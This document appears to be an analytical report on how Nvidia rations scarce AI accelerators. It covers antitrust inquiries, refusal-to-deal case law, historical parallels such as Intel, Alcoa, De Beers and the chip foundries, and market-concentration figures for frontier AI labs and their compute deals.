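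Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control an important channel for distributing AI and use it to hurt competitors. Nvidia declined to comment on the inquiry, but it has promised to keep the platform open. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports Nvidia's assurance that Hugging Face will work with other chip and cloud providers. Ownership could still give Nvidia another way to shut out a lab, because a lab that distributes open models through Hugging Face would depend on Nvidia for its audience as well as its chips.

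LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds could also expose the company to an antitrust suit. The risk is awkward for regulators too, because the financing creates competitors for the hyperscalers.

The Justice Department is separately investigating the smuggling of chips to China. It has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

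France's competition authority raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 during a wider inquiry into cloud computing, and then opened a case on Nvidia itself. In a 2024 study, the authority warned that the AI industry depended heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software. Its head of investigations said in July 2026 that the case was nearing its end (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A decision could set an early European precedent for AI chips.

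The Chinese case has gone furthest, and it directly concerns Nvidia's duty to supply customers. China approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on seven conditions, two of them confidential. The other five cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026). The supply condition required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers. In December 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation began investigating whether Nvidia had met the conditions. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law and said it would investigate further. Nvidia said it complies with the law in all respects.

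This finding is weak evidence about how Nvidia treats competing labs. US export controls had already stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so it could hardly have met Chinese demand in full, and the US and Chinese governments were in a trade dispute.

In December 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said that Nvidia's general counsel had told Congress of a further promise in the agreement, not to move certain critical technology to the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) reports that Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applied, and that Nvidia declined to comment. *NVIDIA's agreement with a Chinese regulator reportedly ran deeper than Huang's testimony* (Bonifacic, 2026) points out that Huang had repeatedly told Congress that the United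 States should have "first and most" access to Nvidia's AI chips. A supplier that promises priority to one government and continued supply to another may be unable to keep both promises in a shortage.

### When is it illegal to refuse a customer?

US law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), but with an exception for companies that aim to create or maintain a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolization, covers those cases. (Jing's article calls it Section 2 of the Clayton Act, which is a different law on price discrimination.)

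*Aspen Skiing* (1985) shows when a refusal can break that law. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales with no convincing reason except to harm its competitor.

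The Court limited such claims in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of a competing phone company complained that Verizon gave competitors poor access to its local network. The Court rejected the antitrust claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of what Section 2 covers. It was also reluctant to have judges set the terms on which companies must deal with one another. Jing mentions the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must share an input that others cannot do without, but the Court noted in *Trinko* that it had never recognized it.

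A lab that Nvidia refused to supply would have trouble winning in court under these precedents. The ski company lost money by refusing to sell tickets, and a court would look for a similar sacrifice by Nvidia. During a shortage Nvidia would sacrifice nothing, because it could sell the same chips to another buyer at the same price on the same day.

Another difficulty for the lab is that it buys from Nvidia and mostly does not compete with it. Refusing to supply the lab does nothing to protect Nvidia's position in chips, and may even push the lab toward AMD or Google. The lab's case would be stronger if it were designing its own accelerator, or if Nvidia owned one of the lab's competitors.

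Penalties for buying rival chips are easier to challenge. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the only daily newspaper in an Ohio town refused to print advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal attempt to monopolize. The newspaper could turn advertisers away for many reasons, but it could not use its monopoly to keep them from a competitor. If Nvidia cut a lab's allocation because the lab had bought from AMD, the case would closely resemble *Lorain Journal*. The lab would still have to prove why its allocation fell, and in a shortage Nvidia could point to many other reasons.

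European Union law is stricter on dominant companies. Under Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, they have a special responsibility not to distort competition. One form of abuse it lists is treating customers differently in equivalent transactions, which puts some at a competitive disadvantage. A lab could therefore complain that it got worse terms than a competitor without having to show that Nvidia gave up any profit. Since *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), EU courts have also been suspicious of discounts that reward customers for buying everything from a dominant seller.

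In *MEO* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice limited the rule by requiring evidence that the difference in treatment could distort competition between the customers. It also observed that a seller that does not compete with its customers usually has no interest in driving one of them out of the market. That presumption would be weaker if the supplier owned a stake in one lab but not in its competitor.

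A European competition case arose from the oil crisis of 1973–74, when BP cut deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buyer, much more sharply than to other customers. The European Commission decided in 1977 that BP had abused a dominant position, but the Court of Justice overturned the decision the next year. ABG had become only an occasional customer, and the Court held that BP could supply its regular customers first. On that reasoning, Nvidia could defend giving priority to long-standing customers, and a lab with no history of orders would have the weakest claim to its chips.

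## What happened when earlier dominant suppliers rationed scarce goods?

Intel, Alcoa, De Beers and the large chip foundries were dominant suppliers that, before Nvidia, chose which of their competing customers got an input they all needed. Court records, company histories and economic studies show what happened to their customers.

### Intel and the PC makers

In the early 1980s, chip factories were unreliable, so large computer makers wanted a second company, or "second source", to make the same chip. *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (Werdegar, 1994), a California Supreme Court opinion, describes the usual arrangement, in which the company that developed a chip licensed another to make and sell it for a royalty. IBM demanded this for the Intel processor in its first personal computer, which went on sale in 1981. In February 1982, Intel and AMD signed a ten-year agreement under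 which each could become a second source for the other's products.

Some of Intel's managers thought the custom absurd. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008), Dave House, who ran the microprocessor group, recalls that Intel spent about 15 percent of its revenue on research to beat its competitors and then handed them the winning product. Intel decided to be the only source of the 386, a faster processor launched in October 1985. It planned to make the chip in several factories so that a fire or earthquake at one would not cut customers off.

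Buyers want a second source to protect them against high prices as well as accidents, and a single supplier with several factories protects them only against accidents. Intel dealt with the worry about prices by hiding its decision to keep the 386 from AMD. An arbitrator found that from mid-1984 Intel had resolved to accept no more products from AMD, which kept AMD from earning rights to the 386, while letting the industry believe that AMD would make the chip too. One manager wrote in 1985 that Intel needed no second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one." Customers therefore designed their computers around the 386 expecting a second source that Intel did not intend to allow.

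IBM had more influence over Intel than any other customer. It bought 12 percent of the company for $250 million in 1982 (The Christian Science Monitor, *IBM buys big stake in chipmaker*) and owned 20 percent by early 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *IBM is waiving its right to a seat on Intel's board*, 1986). It also had the right to make Intel's new 386 chip itself. Claude Leglise, who managed the chip's marketing, told the Computer History Museum panel that Intel would have done almost anything to get IBM to make a 386 PC, except possibly give it exclusive use of the chip.

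IBM was in no hurry to use the 386 because it had released a PC based on the previous chip, the 286, in 1984 and wanted to keep to a three-year cycle. It also sold engineering workstations for about $15,000, and a much cheaper PC with similar abilities would have competed with them. Compaq, a company only a few years old, released its Deskpro 386 first, in September 1986. heise online's *40 Years of 80386* notes that it was faster than any IBM machine that year or the next. IBM brought out its own 386 computer in 1987, but Leglise thinks it lost the leadership of the PC industry because of the delay.

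Intel made Compaq's success possible by refusing to tie itself to one buyer. It did not give Compaq chips that IBM wanted, and IBM lost its lead mainly because of its own caution.

Intel ran short of working 386 chips in 1987. Early ones made errors in 32-bit arithmetic, and Intel had to correct the design just as demand tripled. Tech Monitor reported that customers could get as many of the faulty chips as they liked, since these still worked as 16-bit processors, but that Intel was allocating the corrected ones. Some in the industry believed that IBM, Compaq and PCs Limited (later Dell) were getting all they wanted, while smaller companies, especially in the Far East, got none. If so, Intel served its main customers first, and these by then included Compaq, the start-up that had overtaken IBM a year earlier.

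Customers whom Intel supplied last helped end its monopoly on the 386 processor. AMD reverse-engineered the chip and began selling its own version in March 1991. It won many of its first orders because Intel was not meeting demand, particularly in the Far East. By January 1993 AMD had taken most of the 386 business, according to Slater (1993), though Intel was by then selling the newer 486. An arbitrator gave AMD a royalty-free license to any Intel technology in its 386, and the California Supreme Court upheld the award.

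### Intel and Intergraph

In the 1990s, Intel had enough chips, but computer makers also needed technical details and samples of each new processor months before its release. Without them, a company could not have a computer ready on time, and some models stayed on sale for only six months. Intel gave this early access to most large customers.

The Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Intel Corporation* (1998) alleges that Intel withdrew technical information about its processors from three customers who had asserted patents against Intel or other buyers of its chips. Intel then had about 80 percent of world sales of general-purpose processors by value. Compaq, one of the three, was Intel's largest customer and bought more than $2 billion worth of chips in 1997. Another, Digital Equipment, bought about $250 million worth a year and also made its own processor, Alpha, which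 outperformed Intel's. After Digital sued over its patents, Intel demanded its samples back and had a Digital employee publicly ejected from an industry meeting. Compaq and Digital both eventually licensed their technology to Intel.

Intergraph, which made computers for engineers and designers, refused to do so. It had once made its own processor, Clipper, but by 1996 it relied entirely on Intel. According to the complaint, Intel stopped sending it technical information and didn't tell it about a known fault in a chip, so Intergraph had to redesign a circuit board. Intergraph sued, and in April 1998 a federal judge in Alabama ordered Intel to restore its access and set aside chips for it.

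A judge ordered Intel to supply Intergraph with new chips not yet on general sale, either in the quantities Intergraph forecast or in proportion to what similar competitors received (quoted in the appeal court's opinion, *Intergraph Corporation v. Intel Corporation*, FindLaw). The first option would have let Intergraph get more chips by raising its forecast, as buyers do in the rationing game.

The appeal court canceled the order in November 1999. Intel was powerful in processors, but Intergraph had stopped making them in 1993, so the two did not compete in the market Intel was said to monopolize. Intel also still sold chips to Intergraph on ordinary terms. The court added that nobody had analyzed how Intel's conduct affected competition among workstation makers. Its reasoning would have helped Intel less against Digital, which sold a competing processor.

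By then Intel had settled with the Federal Trade Commission without admitting that it had broken the law. For ten years, the commission's *Decision and Order* (1999) barred Intel from withholding early information, or basing supply decisions on a patent dispute, unless the customer was trying to stop production of the chips. Intel had to keep records of such decisions for five years. But the order still let Intel decide whom to supply on other business grounds, including "constrained product (including sample) supply" and a customer's order rate and payment history. In a shortage as long as Nvidia's, those exceptions could justify almost any allocation.

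The Federal Trade Commission argued that Intel's threats would discourage its customers from inventing their own processor technology. Orson Swindle, one of the four commissioners who voted, dissented because he saw no reason to believe this, the commission reported. The harm to Intergraph is easier to document than any lasting effect on the industry. In April 2002 Intel paid Intergraph $300 million to settle the patent suit and also received some unrelated patents (Intel, 2002). The order expired in 2009.

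### Alcoa and the sheet rollers

Until 1941 Alcoa was the only company in the United States that made new aluminum. It rolled some of the metal into sheet and sold ingots to independent companies that also rolled sheet, so it supplied its own competitors. A 1912 settlement with the government barred it from delaying shipments to those competitors or charging them discriminatory prices. In 1925, after a study by the Federal Trade Commission, Attorney General Harlan Stone wrote that Alcoa appeared to have broken parts of the settlement, but the Justice Department brought no case then.

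The government sued Alcoa in 1937, and in 1945 the appeals court ruled that the company had illegally monopolized the market for aluminum ingot. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, relied mainly on the fact that Alcoa had a very large share of that market and had repeatedly expanded its capacity before competitors could enter. He also found that between 1925 and 1932 Alcoa had imposed what economists call a price squeeze, charging so much for ingot and so little for some kinds of sheet that independent companies rolling ingot into sheet could not make a living.

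Suppose Alcoa makes a pound of ingot for 12 cents and sells it for 20. Rolling costs 8 cents, and Alcoa sells finished sheet for 26:

Independent roller: 26 − 20 − 8 = −2 cents

Alcoa, selling sheet: 26 − 12 − 8 = 6 cents

Alcoa, selling ingot: 20 − 12 = 8 cents

The roller loses money on every pound, but Alcoa also earns less on sheet than it would by selling the same ingot to the roller. Alcoa might have accepted lower earnings to drive the rollers out. The economist Martin Perry offered another explanation in *Forward Integration by Alcoa* (1980). Some customers, such as steelmakers who used aluminum to remove oxygen from molten steel, would pay a high price for ingot. Many buyers of finished aluminum products would switch to other metals unless the price was low. If Alcoa had sold ingot cheaply to the rollers, they could have resold it to the steelmakers. By rolling sheet itself, Alcoa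 could charge the product buyers a low price and the steelmakers a high one. The rollers would suffer under either explanation.

The ruling on monopoly depended on how Hand measured Alcoa's share of the market. The share was over 90 percent if he counted the ingot Alcoa used in its own mills and excluded recycled metal, but only 33 percent if he excluded that ingot and counted recycled metal. He chose the first measure. A court deciding whether Google's use of its own TPUs belongs in the accelerator market would face a similar choice.

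The decision itself did little to create competition. The government had paid for new aluminum plants during the Second World War, and afterwards it sold many of them to two other companies, Reynolds and Kaiser. By 1950 Alcoa had about 51 percent of US capacity, Reynolds 31 percent and Kaiser 18 percent. Those shares give a concentration index of about 3,900, down from 10,000 when Alcoa was the only producer. In 1950 a judge declined to break Alcoa up.

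### De Beers and its boxes

Diamonds were scarce for most of the twentieth century partly because De Beers limited the supply. At its height, it sold more than 80 percent of the world's rough diamonds, some from its own mines and the rest bought from other producers. When demand was weak, it stockpiled stones to keep prices up.

De Beers invited a limited number of cutters and dealers to its offices about ten times a year to buy diamonds. Buyers could say beforehand what they wanted, but De Beers decided which stones went into each buyer's box and set one price for the whole box. Buyers could not haggle or pick out single stones, and those who refused a box risked not being invited back.

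Roy Kenney and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Economics of Block Booking* (1983) that this practice, though it looks like bullying, also saved both sides money. De Beers sorted its stones into more than 2,000 categories, but stones within a category still varied. Suppose two stones in the same category each cost 100, but one is worth 125 and the other 95. Buyers who could choose would spend time looking for the better stone and leave the other unsold. If De Beers sells the two together for 200, nobody needs to search, and the buyer still gains 20.

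That gain also gives De Beers power over the buyer. A buyer who gets ten such boxes a year gains 200. If one box turns out to be worth only 190, 10 less than its price, the buyer still accepts it, because refusing would put the yearly gain of 200 at risk.

If Nvidia's prices are below what the market would bear, its customers are in a similar position, because they might accept conditions they would otherwise reject for fear of losing a valuable place in its queue. US officials have asked whether Nvidia offered larger allocations to buyers of networking equipment. Such offers would resemble a De Beers box, though nobody has shown that Nvidia made them.

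De Beers used its power to control what buyers did with their stones. In the late 1970s, when inflation was high, Israeli dealers borrowed money to hoard rough diamonds. De Beers responded with surcharges of up to 40 percent and smaller allocations. Its system supported many independent cutters and dealers, but they depended on its favor. Those who weren't invited to buy directly from De Beers had to buy from those who were, usually at a higher price.

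New sources of supply weakened the system. An important Australian mine began selling its diamonds independently in 1996, Canadian mines opened soon afterwards, and Russia sold more of its stones elsewhere. By 2000 De Beers' share had fallen to around 60 percent, and the company said it would stop trying to manage the world's supply. In 2004 it pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the price of industrial diamonds and paid a $10 million fine.

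### The foundries and the carmakers

When the pandemic closed car showrooms in the spring of 2020, carmakers cut their orders for parts, including chips. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, gave the freed capacity to makers of phones, laptops and games consoles, which were selling well. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the foundries were full.

Most carmakers had never dealt with a chip foundry. They bought components from firms such as Bosch, which bought chips from firms such as Infineon, which had TSMC make some of them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told *Time* in 2021 that the carmakers complaining to him were his customer's customer's customer. Cars accounted for only about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2020, so the company also had little commercial reason to put carmakers first.

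The rule was close to the one Huang describes. Companies that had canceled their orders went to the back of the queue, behind those that had kept theirs. A missing chip worth a few dollars could hold up a car worth $40,000, so carmakers would have paid many times the normal price. Foundries raised prices in 2021, but not by enough to eliminate the queue.

Some buyers then ordered more than they needed. TSMC's Liu suspected this because electronics factories were taking in more chips than they were shipping in products, and he had his staff work out which customers were actually short. De Beers also had to distinguish need from hoarding, and Nvidia has the same problem with its customers' forecasts.

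The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the chip shortage would cost carmakers 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in sales that year. Some carmakers lost more than others. Toyota had kept several months' supply of chips since the earthquake of 2011 disrupted its suppliers, and in 2021 it sold more cars in the United States than General Motors, which had led that market since 1931. The shortage drove none of the leading carmakers out of the market, and General Motors regained first place the next year.

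Demand for phones and PCs fell in 2022, which freed some capacity, but carmakers remained short of certain chips into 2023. By then several carmakers had decided not to rely on their suppliers' suppliers again. Ford announced a partnership with the foundry GlobalFoundries in 2021, and General Motors reserved capacity there in 2023.

### Which supplier does Nvidia most resemble?

| Supplier | Did it compete with its buyers? | Could buyers go elsewhere? | Was output short or held back? |
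|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 386 | Hardly | Not for a compatible chip until 1991, though IBM could make its own | Short in 1987 |
| Intel, 1990s | With Digital in processors | Only by redesigning their computers | Chips plentiful, early access held back |
| Alcoa | Yes, in sheet | Scrap and some imports | Held back by a high price |
| De Beers | Very little | A few independent mines | Held back |
| Foundries | Mostly not | Other foundries, also full | Short |
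| Nvidia | With makers of custom chips | Custom chips and AMD, both limited | Short |

Suppliers treated particular customers worst when the supplier wanted something other than a sale. Intel wanted patents, and De Beers wanted buyers who would help keep prices stable. Alcoa may have wanted to take the rollers' business, or only to charge two prices. When chips were truly short, as in 1987 and 2021, some customers could suffer without any such motive. Small buyers and those who had canceled orders went without because others were larger or had kept theirs.

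These cases show what can happen when a dominant supplier rations scarce goods, and why, but not how often such suppliers abuse a shortage, because famous cases are not a representative sample. Intel's memos about AMD are public because the two companies spent 355 days in arbitration hearings. The Alcoa record exists because the government sued, and the foundries attracted attention because car factories stopped. A supplier that divided its output fairly for a few years would have left few records, and so would one whose customers were too frightened to complain.

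Intel in 1987 is the closest match for Nvidia. It designed a chip that its customers' software depended on, did not compete with those customers by selling computers under its own name, and could not make enough chips to meet demand. It also wanted many computer makers to use the chip and would not reserve it for the largest. The foundries followed an allocation rule more like Nvidia's, but they made chips to their customers' designs and had much less control over what those customers could build.

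The comparison fails first because the financial ties run in the opposite direction. IBM, a customer, owned part of Intel, whereas Nvidia owns parts of its customers and guarantees some of their debts. IBM could use its stake and its manufacturing rights to put pressure on Intel. A lab funded by Nvidia has no such leverage, although the guarantees give Nvidia a reason to keep that lab in business.

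Intel also controlled its own production. In 1987 it had two factories making the 386 and was preparing more, so it could end the shortage largely by itself, whereas Nvidia has to wait for TSMC and the memory makers to add capacity.

Finally, a competitor could copy the 386. AMD's version ran the same programs, so a computer maker that Intel had neglected could switch without rewriting any software. AMD needed almost five years after the 386 became available to bring it out. Nvidia plans a new generation or a major upgrade every year, so a copy that took as long would be several generations out of date. Labs that Nvidia leaves waiting have to adapt their software to a different kind of accelerator instead, which needs the same scarce memory.

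## Has spreading chips made frontier AI less concentrated?

Many more companies make AI models than make the parts those models depend on. Akimitsu calculates the concentration index for most steps of the supply chain as of July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated:

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
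| AI models, by usage | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud, by revenue | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

The study gives no index for accelerators, only an analysts' estimate that one firm supplies about 86 percent. That share alone would put the index at about 7,400 or higher. Of the layers in the table, Nvidia's allocation could affect only models and cloud, because the others are upstream of it.

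The figure for models is weak evidence about the frontier. It covers a single day of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The study also reports an index of about 490 for 2025, based on how many frontier models each developer released. But that count includes 164 models, so it covers far more developers than the few labs that train the most capable ones. If only five labs of equal size could train those models, the index would be 2,000, above the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market.

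AI models look much more concentrated when measured by country. When Akimitsu assigns each model to its developer's country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese developers released 79 of the 164 models and US developers released 68, which puts the index at a little over 4,000. Nvidia's allocation of chips has little influence on this divide, because US export controls largely determine which chips Chinese labs can buy.

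### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each large company owns. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's custom chips to Amazon, most of AMD's accelerators to Meta and Microsoft, and Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group. It divides Nvidia's chips using each buyer's estimated share of data center revenue. Those shares give a concentration index for Nvidia's buyers of about 715 in 2024 and about 830 in 2025, if every buyer except the five hyperscalers counts as very small. The index rose slightly, mainly because Meta and Oracle bought more, but neither figure is high.

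Custom chips make a bigger difference. The last column of this table adds Google's TPUs to Nvidia's 2025 output, valuing both at roughly what they cost to make ($12.5 billion and $50 billion):

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's chips | Share of Nvidia's chips and TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 17% |
| Meta | 13% | 10% |
| Google | 9% | 27% |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% |
| Oracle | 7.5% | 6% |
| Everyone else | 40.5% | 32% |
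| Index | 830 | 1,220 |

Google moves from a tie for third place to first. This estimate is crude because it leaves out Amazon's custom chips and covers only one year of purchases. But a single year matters a lot, since Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

The same shares suggest that Nvidia's allocation could have only a limited effect on concentration. Suppose next year's orders follow the 2025 pattern and Nvidia can fill seven eighths of them. If it served the hyperscalers in full and made everyone else wait, the index for its buyers would rise from 830 to about 1,080. If it served everyone else first, the index would fall to about 675. Both figures are well below the 1,800 mark. However, the index is a poor measure of how small buyers fare. A lab with 2 percent of the chips adds only 4 points, so the index would barely change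 if that lab disappeared.

### Labs that grew on Nvidia's chips

xAI is the best evidence that spreading chips helped create a new frontier lab. It had no accelerator of its own and no hyperscaler behind it, but it filled its own data centers with Nvidia's chips. The first, Colossus 1, holds more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Huang told Patel that Nvidia helped xAI run its systems. If Nvidia had sold only to hyperscalers, xAI would have had to rent chips from competitors such as Google.

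But xAI's owner, Elon Musk, could raise a lot of money and build quickly, so the company would probably have obtained plenty of chips in an auction too. Its success is therefore better evidence for selling to outsiders than for Nvidia's way of rationing chips.

Neoclouds do not train frontier models, so they affect the number of labs only through the computing power they rent out. Some of that computing power now goes to frontier labs. Parekh reports that a draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus included up to $86 billion for two neoclouds, Lambda and the Nvidia-backed Nscale. Without the neoclouds, the hyperscalers might have built the same capacity, though they would probably have charged the labs more.

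Google's lab trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which is evidence against spreading chips having had a large effect. In an April interview with Huang, Patel said that arguably two of the world's top three models, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, had been trained on TPUs. Nvidia's allocation can't explain how those two labs reached the frontier.

### How Anthropic did without Nvidia

Anthropic is the better test of whether a lab needs Nvidia, because it did not start out inside a company that makes accelerators. It grew on chips from Google and Amazon, its early investors. Huang told Patel that Nvidia had not made a similar investment because he assumed labs could raise money from venture capital firms. He said he had not realized that no such firm would put $5 billion to $10 billion into a lab. He called this "my miss", but added that Nvidia was in no position to invest that much at the time.

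In November 2025, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which relies mainly on Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic later made larger agreements for non-Nvidia chips. Invezz's *Anthropic taps SpaceX AI data center to expand Claude capacity* (2026) lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027.

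Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said that the growth of Google's and Amazon's chips was "100% Anthropic." He left out Google's own use of TPUs. But he is probably right that other labs would struggle to follow Anthropic, because very few companies can offer both billions of dollars and enough accelerators to train a frontier model. Anthropic also remained dependent on Amazon and on Google, which trains competing models.

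Anthropic then ran short of computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Customers were hitting usage limits, and much of the capacity Anthropic had ordered would not arrive until 2027. It therefore rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which could provide more than 300 megawatts within a month, Axios reported.

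By November, Anthropic's main commitments looked like this:

| Supplier | Main accelerators | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | Amazon's custom chips | At least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes the first three amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. The SpaceX figure is a maximum. Estimates of Anthropic's total planned spending also mix firm and possible purchases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower total than Parekh's $750 billion, which includes up to $150 billion that was still under negotiation.

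Nvidia's chips may account for about half of Anthropic's spending on computing power over the next year. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, the SpaceX contracts would cost $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. SpaceX would therefore receive about 45 percent of the combined amount, and some of Microsoft's share would also pay for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's share of the computing power itself is probably lower, because Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity.

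Anthropic's dependence on Nvidia's chips could grow further. Musk says that Anthropic may want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That would equal Anthropic's 2026 agreements with Amazon and Google combined. Anthropic reached the frontier largely without Nvidia, but it has needed Nvidia's chips to meet customer demand during the shortage.

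### When labs rent chips to each other

Nvidia decides who buys its chips but not who uses them, because buyers can rent them out. SpaceX bought chips that xAI could have used to compete with Anthropic and Google, then rented many of them to both companies.

The terms of the Anthropic deal have changed, so many reports of it are out of date. The original deal cost $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end it on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison quotes. Anthropic's later filing describes larger agreements. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that these run into 2029 and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

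Anthropic has firmly committed to only a small part of the $120.5 billion. Under the new terms, either side can first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Both agreements could end by the end of May, in which case Anthropic would pay the full rate for at most six months from December, or about $19 billion.

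SpaceX may have had technical reasons for renting out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that transmission delays and mismatched chips made it hard for SpaceX to link the site to its other data centers. Some observers took the deal as a sign that xAI was falling behind. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that labs trying to stay at the frontier do not give up computing power (quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). Willison pointed out that xAI was keeping its larger site, Colossus 2, for its own work, but later added that Anthropic had booked capacity there too.

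Google's contract shows that even a lab with its own accelerators can run short of computing capacity. The Next Web reports that Google wanted the extra capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. According to the filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Google could leave the contract, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX was more than a month late delivering the chips. Epoch also cites an industry analyst who claims that a TPU shortage has forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia's GPUs.

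Resale can undo an even allocation. Suppose Nvidia sells 40 chips to lab A and 30 each to labs B and C. C then rents 25 of its chips to A:

By owner: 40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400

By user: 65² + 30² + 5² = 5,150

A regulator who looked only at Nvidia's sales would miss the increase. But resale can also help smaller labs and those waiting for Nvidia's chips. SpaceX rents computing power to Reflection AI for $150 million a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

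Nvidia's first allocation still affects who controls chips after they are rented out, because the owner can refuse a tenant or take the chips back. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic had a short term, which Musk wrote in May "was our request, not Anthropic's." The short term let SpaceX earn money from a competitor without giving up the chips for long. If every lab could rent any chip at the market price, the first allocation would determine who earned the rent but would have little effect on which labs could train frontier models.

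### Many labs, few suppliers

The economist Jason Furman has called the market for language models "fiercely competitive." Jing argues that this appearance hides how closely the companies are tied together. The number of labs and their independence are separate questions, because several labs can rely on the same chip supplier, rent from the same cloud provider and take money from the same investor. Four leading labs overlap in all of these ways:

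| Lab | Main accelerators | Provides its computing power | Suppliers that own or fund it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | TPUs | Google, SpaceX | Google's parent, Alphabet |
| Anthropic | TPUs, Amazon's chips, Nvidia | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia |
| xAI | Nvidia | SpaceX | SpaceX, Nvidia |

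If Nvidia stopped selling chips, xAI would have no obvious source of new ones, and OpenAI, whose computing Huang describes as "vastly Nvidia," would have very few. Anthropic and Google would lose some capacity but could keep training on other accelerators. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, Anthropic would lose its largest long-term supplier. So Nvidia does not control every frontier lab's chip supply, but by withholding chips, Nvidia and Google together could badly damage all three of the labs that Google does not own.

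Loans and investments can make these ties harder to break. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders and lenders. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic uses the Broadcom notes to finance its chip rent, and the 9 percent interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. Amazon has capped its stake at 12 percent, which limits its influence as a shareholder but not as a supplier.

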